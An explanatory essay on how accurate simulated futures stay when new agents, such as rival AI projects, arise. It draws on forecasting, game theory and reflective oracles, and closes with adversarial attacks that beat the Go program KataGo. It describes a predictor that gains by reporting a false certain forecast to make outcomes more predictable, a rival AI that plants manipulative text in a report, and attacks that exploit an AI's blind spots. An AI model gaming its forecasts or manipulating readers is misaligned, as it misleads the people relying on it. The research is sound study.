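# Simulated futures in which new agents can arise: how accurate they stay and what they can be used for

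## What makes a simulated future accurate, and what a new agent changes

A simulated future is any course of events that someone computes or plays out from a starting state, such as today's weather, a position on a game board or the present condition of an industry. People may produce one with physical equations, a trained neural network, a written scenario or a room of people playing roles. They use simulated futures to choose between plans, to check that an AI system will behave safely, and to forecast. A simulation's prediction horizon is how far ahead of the present it reaches.

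In research on AI agents, a world model is the part of a system that predicts what happens next. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this step as s' ~ p(· | s, a, e), where s is the current state, a the action, e the environment and s' the next state. To simulate a longer future, one draws a next state, picks a next action and feeds both back into the model, repeating this for as many steps as needed. An error at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

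Suppose a laboratory that develops AI wants to compare plans for its next twenty years. It describes the present world, including its own staff and computers, its competitors and the relevant governments, and runs a simulation forward from there one year at a time. In the fifth simulated year, a group that did not exist at the start builds an AI more capable than the laboratory's own. This group is a new agent, meaning an actor that can plan and was not in the simulation's starting state. It is also a rival AI project, meaning a new agent (or the group building one) that pursues advanced AI independently of the simulation's user. Its AI may also be unaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people it affects. From the fifth year on, whether the laboratory's plan succeeds depends partly on what the new group decides. If such a group arises in the world but not in the simulation,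 the last fifteen simulated years will not match what happens.

### Three standards of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well a simulated future matches the world in the respects its user relies on. Zhu writes that a model need not reproduce every detail of reality, only the properties that matter for its purpose, so what counts as an error depends on what the user wants to know.

The most demanding users want the single course of events that will in fact occur. The laboratory's simulation would give them that only if the same rival appeared in the same year in the simulation and in the world. In weather forecasting, tiny errors in the starting state grow, so there is always a limit to how far ahead forecasters can predict any detail, according to the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?*. The conventional limit for single-course forecasts is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability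 Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful results to at least 33 days on past weather, after an optimiser had adjusted the starting states to reduce the forecast error. Starting states that good therefore exist, but finding them required knowing the weather that followed, so the method can't be used to forecast next month.

A more modest standard is to get the probabilities of different courses of events right. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) states the ideal as F = G, where F is the forecaster's distribution and G is the distribution that actually generates the data. Nobody observes G, so forecasters check two properties, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is statistical consistency between forecasts and observations, so events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, and the usual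 aim is the sharpest forecast that remains calibrated. The standard method in weather forecasting is to run the model many times. *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes 51 runs from slightly different starting conditions, which forecasters turn into probabilities. By this standard, rivals to the laboratory need to arrive by the fifth year only in the right share of runs. This is harder to check for the laboratory than for a weather centre, which can compare its forecasts with the outcome every day, because the laboratory has only one twenty-year stretch to compare.

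Some users need a simulation only to get a decision right, which may mean ranking plans correctly or finding a safe bound, such as a guarantee that a plan carries at most a 1% chance of disaster. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a precise version of the ranking requirement for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function estimates the future reward available from each state. A policy's Bellman operator updates that estimate by setting each state's value to the expected immediate reward plus the (usually discounted) expected value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, relative to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in those sets. A planner who needs only those updates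 will reach the same values with either model, however much the models differ in other ways.

An experiment with a video game shows that a simulation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network on 10,000 recordings of random play in a game where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained an artificial player entirely inside the network's simulation of the game and scored it by the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. A "temperature" setting controlled how much randomness the simulation contained. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The player averaged 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 from random play. At 1.15, the fireballs could fly more erratically than real ones and the player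 sometimes died for no visible reason, yet it averaged 1,092 steps in the real game, against 918 in the simulation. Scores varied widely from run to run, but the results are clear enough to show that the deliberately noisier simulation was much better to plan in. Ha and Schmidhuber could compare the temperatures because they tested each resulting player in the real game, whereas nobody can test a twenty-year plan in the real world before carrying it out.

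### How a new agent spoils a simulation

The simplest failure is that the model omits the new agent. Researchers on multi-agent systems call a system closed if its set of agents stays the same and open if agents can enter or leave. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, found that virtually all the work it covered assumed closed systems, and it called efficient modelling in open ones a significant unsolved challenge. Later work has taken up this challenge, including *PLATO* (2026), which studies teams whose members and tasks both change. *Introspective Environment Modeling* observes that for a system operating in the physical world, even the set of agents can be hard to predict, let alone their behaviour.

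One might hope that a sufficiently capable AI would learn about possible newcomers without anyone listing them. A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gives that hope some support and also shows where it runs out. They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. If P is the true probability of some transition, n the number of sub-goals the agent can string together and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, then the error in the model that its behaviour reveals is at most

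√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 5%, such as the arrival of a rival in a given year, and an agent with n = 20 and δ = 10%, the permitted error is about 7.5 percentage points. This is larger than P itself, so the theorem allows a competent agent whose world model contains no rivals at all. Reducing the permitted error to 2.5 points would require an n of about 170. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an imperfect agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. They also assume that transition probabilities never change and that every state is reachable from every other. A permanent takeover by a rival would violate the second assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, though the world model recovered from them is worse.

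Later evidence does not always correct a predictor that has left out a possibility. A predictor that updates by Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of what it observes, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Game theorists say that a predictor has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the way the other agents actually behave. Without a grain of truth, a predictor will keep attributing a rival's behavior to something else, even when it observes the rival directly.

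Adding an agent to a simulation increases the computation it needs. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) considers robots fighting wildfires together, any of which may drop out and return. In common planning methods, each robot has to simulate what every neighbour does whenever it samples a possible outcome, so it gets through fewer samples and its estimates of which action is best get worse. The paper considers only known robots and excludes new entrants. A rival AI with as much computing power as the simulator is far harder to simulate, because a full simulation of its reasoning could use up all the simulator's computing power. The user can substitute a simpler approximation of the rival, but the approximation's decisions may then be wrong where they matter.

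The rival may also react to the forecast. Suppose the laboratory publishes its estimate p of the chance that a rival launches a project next year, and a potential rival reads it. The rival launches if p is below 50%, because it expects an unprepared competitor, and stays out otherwise. Any forecast below 50% then guarantees a launch and any other forecast prevents one, so no published number is correct. A correct forecast can exist if the rival reacts more gradually. For example, if the chance of a launch were 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Even then, the forecast helps cause the outcome it describes, and if several forecasts would each be correct once published, something has to determine which one the laboratory publishes.

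A new agent can do a different kind of damage by shaping the output that the user reads. Suppose the laboratory asks its simulation for the safety report its staff will write in the twentieth year. If a rival's AI has taken over the laboratory's computers by then, it may have written that report, and a highly accurate simulation will reproduce the text, including anything put there to influence readers. More accuracy doesn't protect against this, because the danger comes from a person in the present reading the text and acting on it.

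Fixing one of these difficulties can make others worse. A simulation that leaves out the rival takes less computation, is easier to keep stable, and produces output that no rival has shaped, but it describes the wrong future. Including the rival corrects this, but the simulation may then take too much computation to run, have no stable answer, or produce output that is unsafe to read.

### How quickly futures without a rival become rare

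How much the omission matters depends heavily on how far ahead the simulation predicts. Suppose that, if no rival has arisen yet, the chance that one arises in the next year is a constant h. The chance that none arises that year is then 1 − h, so the share of simulated futures still without a rival after T years is (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly chance h | Free after 5 years | Free after 20 years | Free after 50 years |
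|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

At 5% a year, fewer than half of the futures are still without a rival after about fourteen years. The 5% is illustrative, and the right figure depends on what counts as a rival. If being overtaken on a test of capability were enough, h would be close to one. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language models, changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The count is by model, so some of those changes may be a laboratory overtaking its own earlier model. Even the longest lead, GPT-4's, lasted about a year, according to Epoch AI, which compiles the index. The rival in the example has to be a newcomer strong enough to upset a twenty-year plan, which is much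 rarer, and nobody has a good record for estimating how often that happens.

The laboratory could discard every run in which a rival arises and study the rest. If a rival has a 5% chance of arising each year, this discards 64% of the twenty-year runs and 92% of the fifty-year ones. That wastes computation, but the bigger problem is that the remaining runs are unrepresentative. Keeping only those runs is a case of conditioning, which means asking what follows given that some stated facts hold. Rivals may have failed to arise because advanced AI proved harder to build than expected, because governments restricted it, or because a war ended the research, so such worlds are more common among the remaining runs than among all the runs.

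Suppose the laboratory does not know the yearly hazard h and gives even odds to 1% and 9%, which average to 5%. After twenty years, 82% of the low-hazard futures are still free of a rival, against 15% of the high-hazard ones. Overall, 48% of futures are free of a rival, compared with 36% for a known hazard of 5%, because so many of the low-hazard futures remain free. About 84% of the rival-free futures are low-hazard, so a laboratory that tests its plan only on these has tested it mostly in worlds where rivals were unlikely from the start. The same shift occurs when someone asks a predictive model, a system trained to predict what observations or documents will come next, about a future in which no advanced AI exists.

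### Planning, verification and forecasting

A simulation used for planning has to rank the options correctly, so an omission that lowers every option's value equally does no harm. Suppose an open plan, under which the laboratory publishes its research, is worth 100 without a rival and 20 with one, while a guarded plan is worth 80 and 60. The open plan is better as long as the chance of a rival is below one third. With h at 5%, that chance is 23% over five years and 64% over twenty, so a planner who ignores rivals would choose the open plan, which is right for the shorter period but wrong for the longer one. The search for a good plan also tends to find the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber's artificial player learned to move in ways that extinguished fireballs, which worked only in the simulated game. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), which trained a policy in a learned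 simulator of a ten-hero battle game, states that "a world model is wrong where the policy goes". While the policy's results were collapsing, its wins in the real game tracked its kills and deaths in real play, but not its simulated reward or simulated deaths. Continually adding real experience fixed the problem. A simulator without rivals similarly makes publishing everything and cutting the security budget look attractive, because it omits the rival that such plans would provoke.

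Verification, the attempt to show that a system or plan satisfies a safety requirement, needs a bound that holds in the real world. A simulation without rivals might put the chance of disaster at 0.5%, below a limit of 1%. If rivals arise in 64% of futures and one in ten of those futures ends in disaster, the true figure is above 6%. The verifier does not need an exact value of h, the yearly chance that a rival arises, and may be unable to give a single probability at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. One response is to plan for the worst case in a range. If h could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the verifier would use 10% and assume that only 12% of twenty-year futures stay free of a rival. Overstating the threat keeps the bound safe, but no plan will pass if the simulated rival can do anything at all. Another response, from *Introspective Environment Modeling*, is to work out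 the assumptions under which the system behaves correctly and monitor them during operation. "No rival has appeared" could be such an assumption, provided that somebody can detect a rival in time to act.

Forecasters need the probabilities themselves, not just a ranking of plans or proof of a limit. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes proper scoring rules as the recommended way to evaluate these probabilities. Under such a rule, forecasters score best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned zero probability to a new rival if one arrives. The philosopher Wendy Parker recalls a 1994 warning from Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz that impressive past performance does not guarantee a model's future performance. For example, a model that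 predicted an industry well for ten years in which no new company entered has not been tested on a new company's arrival.

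## Predicting agents as capable as the predictor

A new company that ignores forecasts is hard to predict mainly because there are so few recorded cases like it. A rival that works out the forecast and acts on it poses a different problem, which more data and faster computers may not solve.

### A rival that does the opposite

Suppose the laboratory writes a program, F, that takes a description of the present world and predicts whether a rival project will launch in the coming year. The rival has a copy of F and the same description, and it always runs F and does the opposite of what F predicts. Any prediction F outputs is therefore wrong, and the only alternative is that F never outputs one. For example, if F tries to simulate the rival, the simulated rival runs F, which simulates the rival again, and so on without end. Logicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument. It doesn't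 depend on F's speed or data, so improving F doesn't help if the rival gets the improved copy too.

An opponent can make a forecaster's predictions wrong even when they are probabilities. The 1996 working version of Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), a study of players who try to learn each other's behaviour, describes an opponent with two actions, Left and Right. The opponent plays Left for certain whenever the forecaster gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right otherwise. The forecast probability is therefore wrong by at least one half in every period, whatever the forecaster has learned.

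This shows that every forecasting method has some opponent that defeats it, but not that real rivals behave this way. The rival also has to know the forecast. If F needs a thousand hours of computing and the rival has only one, the rival can't run F, so a forecast that the laboratory keeps secret may well be right. Secrecy protects less against a rival as capable as the laboratory, which may be able to reconstruct the forecast from the same public facts.

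The laboratory could also choose between "launch" and "no launch" by tossing a coin that the rival can't see. The rival then knows the odds but not the result, and it can't prevent the laboratory from being right half the time. This is the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One player, here the laboratory, wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium of matching pennies has both players showing heads or tails with equal probability. Each player can then know the other's probabilities exactly and still be unable to predict the other's choice better than chance.

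### Forecasts that stay correct once published

A forecast p stays correct once published if r(p) = p, where r(p) is the chance that the rival launches when the laboratory publishes p. Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point. Suppose that r(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, so a higher forecast makes a launch less likely. Publishing 0 leads to an 80% chance of a launch, and publishing 1 leads to a 20% chance. Solving p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives p = 0.5, so a forecast of 50% stays correct once published.

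The rival from the earlier example, which launches only if the forecast is below 0.5, has no fixed point, because r jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any value in between. If r is continuous, a fixed point must exist, because r(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon used a more general version of this reasoning to argue against the view that public predictions about society cannot be correct. They relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has a fixed point. The theorem covers forecasts of many quantities at once. Simon's example was an election forecast that changes how people vote. A later objection was that he should not have used continuous variables,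 since votes come in whole numbers. But if voters differ in how they react, the result changes only in small jumps as the forecast changes, and a forecast can still come close to the result.

A single rival is a harder case than an electorate, because it either launches or doesn't. The probability of a launch can vary smoothly with the forecast only if the rival's decision involves chance or the forecaster is uncertain about it. Suppose the rival with the 0.5 threshold misreads the published number by up to one percentage point in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The chance of a launch then falls steadily from 100% at a forecast of 49% to 0% at a forecast of 51%, and a forecast of 50% is correct because it produces a 50% chance. But a forecast of 49.5% would produce a 75% chance. The existence of a correct forecast is therefore of little use to a laboratory that can't estimate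 the rival's threshold to within a fraction of a point.

Trial and error may not find a fixed point either. With r(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, a laboratory that publishes a forecast of 20% would see launches 68% of the time. If it then publishes 68%, it sees launches 39% of the time. Each error is 60% as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 50%. If the response is instead 1.4 − 1.8p, cut off at 0 and 1, the correct forecast is still 50%, but the published forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 1. Trial and error also requires enough similar rivals to measure a frequency, which the laboratory is unlikely to have.

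Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that the optimism of 1954 has limits even in economics. In a model of markets under uncertainty, otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* is more hopeful, showing that efficient and accurate prediction is possible regardless of how predictions influence the data. It draws on outcome indistinguishability, a standard under which a chosen set of statistical tests must fail to tell real outcomes from outcomes generated using the forecasts.

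How strict such a standard is depends on the tests. Suppose the laboratory publishes a forecast of 49% on half of all occasions and 51% on the rest, and its rivals have the 0.5 threshold. Launches follow on half the occasions, so the average forecast is right. A test limited to the 49% forecasts would reveal the failure, because a launch followed every one of them.

Even when a correct forecast exists, a predictor that optimizes its score may avoid it. Suppose a higher forecast encourages the rival, with r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so that 60% is correct. Score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting a launch as 1 and no launch as 0, with lower scores better. This scoring rule is proper only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Publishing 60% gives an expected score of 0.24. Publishing 100% raises the chance of a launch to 80% and gives 0.20. The predictor therefore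 does best by saying that a launch is certain, which is false and makes a launch more likely. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that such a predictor gains both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider training that ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome when adjusting the predictor. In the example, this moves p towards r(p) until p settles at 60%.

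### What players can learn about each other

These examples assume that the laboratory knows how the rival reacts. Game theorists have asked whether players could learn this from experience. They usually study a game that the same players repeat forever, with later payoffs counting for less.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved the main positive result. They assume that each player knows their own payoffs, sees all the others' actions, holds independent beliefs about each opponent's strategy and plays a best response to those beliefs. The beliefs must also contain a grain of truth about the opponents' strategies, however small. With probability one, the players then learn to predict the probabilities of each other's actions. Their play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

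Natural beliefs can easily lack a grain of truth. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) consider players of matching pennies who each believe that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. After almost any history, each player's estimate of that bias makes one side look slightly better, so they play that side for certain instead of tossing a coin. Each player's beliefs therefore rule out what the other is actually doing.

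Widening the beliefs to include players who learn doesn't necessarily help, because the best response may become more complicated too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is another strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider.

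Nachbar proved that this conflict is widespread. He starts with a set of "conventional" strategies, such as those that some program below a given length can play, and requires the set to be neutral. A neutral set is symmetric across players and actions, doesn't depend on the payoffs, and doesn't shrink when players get more actions. For each strategy in the set, the set also contains trivial variants, such as one that swaps heads and tails. For each strategy that randomises, it also contains a non-random strategy that always picks one of the actions the randomising one might have picked.

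The theorem covers repeated games between two players, neither of whom has a weakly dominant strategy. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs let both learn to predict all conventional play while each also has a conventional best response. In matching pennies, this holds however patient the players are.

The proof is easy to follow in matching pennies. Suppose the player who wants a match has a conventional strategy s that involves no randomness. By neutrality, the opponent has a conventional strategy that always shows the opposite of what s will show. Against it, s loses every round. If the matcher could learn to predict this opponent, they would do better to abandon s, so s cannot have been a best response to their beliefs. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a randomising strategy is a best response only if the non-random strategies it mixes are best responses too. In the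 program-length example, a player able to predict every short program needs a longer program to use that ability.

Nachbar claimed only that caution and rationality do not rule out failure, not that failure is likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised the theorem. In response, *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every possible strategy. Players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games Nachbar considered, including coordination games, where they benefit from making compatible choices. But a rival that gains by surprising the laboratory is in a game more like matching pennies.

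Foster and Young dropped all restrictions on the players' beliefs and learning rules. Before play begins, a random draw from a continuous distribution slightly changes each payoff, which then stays fixed. Players know the distribution and see every action, but each knows only their own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, maximising their expected payoff given their forecasts. Foster and Young proved that in some games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the opponent, meaning that the average squared gap between that player's forecasts and the opponent's true probabilities does not shrink to zero. Play also does not approach a Nash equilibrium in these games.

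The reason is clearest for players of matching pennies who care only about the current round. If both forecast well and neither randomised, the loser would switch sides, so at least one of them has to randomise. A perfectly rational player does that only when the two sides are exactly equal in value. Suppose the player who wants a mismatch values a win with heads at u and a win with tails at v. If this player forecasts that the opponent will show heads with probability q, heads is worth (1 − q)u and tails is worth qv. These values are equal only if q = u/(u + v). After a given number of rounds, there are finitely many possible histories, so the player could hold only finitely many forecasts q. If u/(u + v) is drawn from a continuous distribution, it has zero probability of equalling any of them.

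This result assumes players who respond with certainty to arbitrarily small differences in value, which real organisations don't do. Its assumption of uncertainty about payoffs is more realistic, since a laboratory facing a new rival will often be unsure of the rival's goals. *The possible and the impossible in multi-agent learning*, from the Brookings Institution, presents the result as an uncertainty principle, in which rational players with enough initial uncertainty about what the others want cannot learn to predict one another, even over infinitely many rounds.

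### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that does contain a grain of truth. They gave every agent access to a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to settle. Given a program T, an input x and a number p, this one answers yes if the probability that T outputs 1 on x is above p, and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The programs may themselves consult the oracle, even about their own behaviour.

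A program can ask the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold, so it follows its rules even though the program contradicts each answer.

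Leike and colleagues then considered all the environments that a program with this oracle can generate, including those that contain other agents. A program with the oracle can also hold a prior over all these environments, update it by Bayes' rule and choose optimal actions. Agents that reason this way therefore include one another among the possibilities they consider.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why this does not contradict the earlier theorems. The set violates Nachbar's requirement about non-random strategies. It contains only countably many strategies, so it cannot accommodate Foster and Young's random payoff changes, which can be any real number in an interval. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, so rational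 players can randomise between them.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players will learn to play well if they don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads and loses two rounds in three. The loser could do better by switching to tails but never tries, because its prior assigns a very high probability to never receiving reward again if it shows tails.

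Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, then for any ε the chance that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to one.

Wyeth and colleagues filled a gap in the 2016 proof by showing that ordinary Bayesian players converge in repeated games whose rules they know. They also showed that Thompson-sampling agents converge even if they don't initially know that other players exist, or how many there are. This is relevant to simulations that leave out new agents, because if the prior covers every environment that a program with the oracle can generate, a rival that nobody listed still has positive probability.

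*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to agents that are part of the world they predict. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, so a hypothesis can include a rival that is forming its own beliefs about the agent. From its hypotheses, the agent derives a self-model, which gives the probability of its next action, and an environment model, which gives the probability of its next observation once it has acted.

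The convergence results are of limited use to a planner. They hold in the limit of infinite time and give no date by which the agents will predict well. Their criterion covers only how well an agent acts from its current position, so an agent that has already lost everything to a rival could meet it. Leike and colleagues note that the agents generally don't learn how others would respond to actions the agents never take, which a laboratory comparing plans would need to know. The equilibrium may also be a poor one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two Thompson-sampling agents may end up defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma.

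Another diagonal argument shows that no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program that could compute the oracle's answer about itself accurately enough could always output the opposite, making the oracle's answer false. But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that converge on the oracle's. At stage k, their program takes the first k questions, runs the programs they refer to for k steps and looks for approximate answers that are consistent with one another. If it can't extend an earlier set of answers, it backtracks. It revises each answer only finitely many times, but nobody can tell which revision is the last, so nobody can tell how close the current answers are to the oracle's.

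| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Predict an opponent whose program halts and never simulates the predictor | Computable |
| Answer every question put to a reflective oracle | Limit-computable for some oracles, computable for none |
| Find mutually optimal strategies in any computable game | Limit-computable |
| Approach equilibrium in an unknown computable game | Limit-computable |

The proofs also require all the agents to use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they can give different answers where the rules allow more than one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It seems unlikely to hold for a rival AI that a hostile group has built independently.

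### The cost of simulating a simulator

If the rival can't discover the forecast, a correct prediction may be possible but require too much computation. If the rival's computers perform N operations in a year and each takes c operations to simulate, a full simulation of that year takes cN operations, unless there is a shortcut to the results. N includes any simulations the rival runs. If the laboratory's computers match the rival's and c is 10, simulating twenty years takes two hundred years. Even if c is 1, the forecast arrives no earlier than the events. If the computing power in the simulated world doubles every year, the twentieth year alone requires more than 500,000 times as many operations as the first.

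The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in 2003, when he asked whether people might be living in a computer simulation. He estimated that simulating the mental history of humankind would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a planet-sized computer might perform 10^42 operations a second. The first estimate is low partly because the simulation would include people's surroundings only in enough detail to stop them noticing anything odd, and partly because it covers a civilisation that does not yet have planet-sized computers. Bostrom noted that simulating a civilisation that had them might take too much computing power, in which case whoever was running the simulation might end it before that stage.

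David Wolpert has shown that a computer could in principle simulate a universe that contains that same computer. His proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain and use its own source code. The theorem guarantees that a suitable program exists but puts no limit on how long it takes to run, so it doesn't help a forecaster who needs an answer before the events occur.

### What a coarse model avoids

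A coarse model replaces the rival's reasoning with a summary of its behaviour, such as a yearly chance of launching or a response curve like 0.8 − 0.6p. This removes most of the computation. In matching pennies, a forecast of "heads half the time" requires none, and at equilibrium a detailed simulation of the opponent's strategy could not improve on it. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may see regular average behaviour even in players who never learn to predict each other. In games like matching pennies, if each player best-responds to how often the other has made each move, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium.

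No amount of computing or simplification can make a published forecast correct if the rival will always act to falsify it. The laboratory can instead keep the forecast private, predict something the rival won't change in response, or choose a plan that works for a range of responses, including the worst it considers possible.

Coarse models also rely on the rival continuing to behave as it did when the laboratory collected its data. A laboratory that has always published its research may be able to estimate how often rivals launch under that policy, but it can infer little from that estimate about what rivals would do if it stopped publishing.

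## Planners that met opponents missing from their simulator: Go and driving

In the board game Go and in simulated driving, researchers have built agents unlike those in a planner's simulator and tested the finished planner against them. No new agent arose by itself during a simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how often rivals will appear. They can show how much a planner's success depends on which agents its simulator contained, and whether adding others restores the lost performance.

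### Go: planning against copies of oneself

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, competing for territory and capturing each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks on it began, learned through self-play, a very large number of games against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead from the current position, and each step that extends the search counts as one visit. When the search reaches the opponent's turn, KataGo's own network supplies the move, so KataGo plans as if its opponent were a copy of itself.

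The rules of Go are known, so KataGo's simulator correctly computes how each move changes the board. There was also a theoretical reason to expect self-play to work, since idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far KataGo fell short of this ideal. They trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They let the adversary query that network but not inspect its weights.

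Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. After they added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

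This cyclic attack won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by being better at Go.

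People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. KataGo does much better against ordinary strong play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start and had studied the program for months. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently with that head start.

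### Why strength against copies did not carry over

Self-play corrects a mistake only if some game exposes it. If KataGo's network overrates the safety of ring-shaped groups, the copy it plays against does too, so neither player tries to capture one and the results do little to correct the network. More search helps only partly, because it relies on the same network to propose moves and evaluate positions.

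An unfamiliar opponent makes moves that KataGo fails to predict and leads the game to positions that KataGo has rarely encountered, where its estimates of who is winning are unreliable. An exact model of the rules doesn't prevent this. A laboratory that simulated every rival as a copy of itself would face a similar problem, because no simulated rival would exploit a weakness that the laboratory's own staff had overlooked.

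KataGo's developer suggested another possible cause, the program's convolutional network. Such a network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, so it might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues checked this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained version of the cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games. They therefore consider self-play a likely remaining cause, although they did not test this by training a comparable program without it.

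### Defending KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing the total computing power used in its training by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

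Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks trained on more such positions, as well as the vision transformer. They also tried a more thorough defence, with nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. New adversaries found a way through every defence:

| Program under attack | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
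|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
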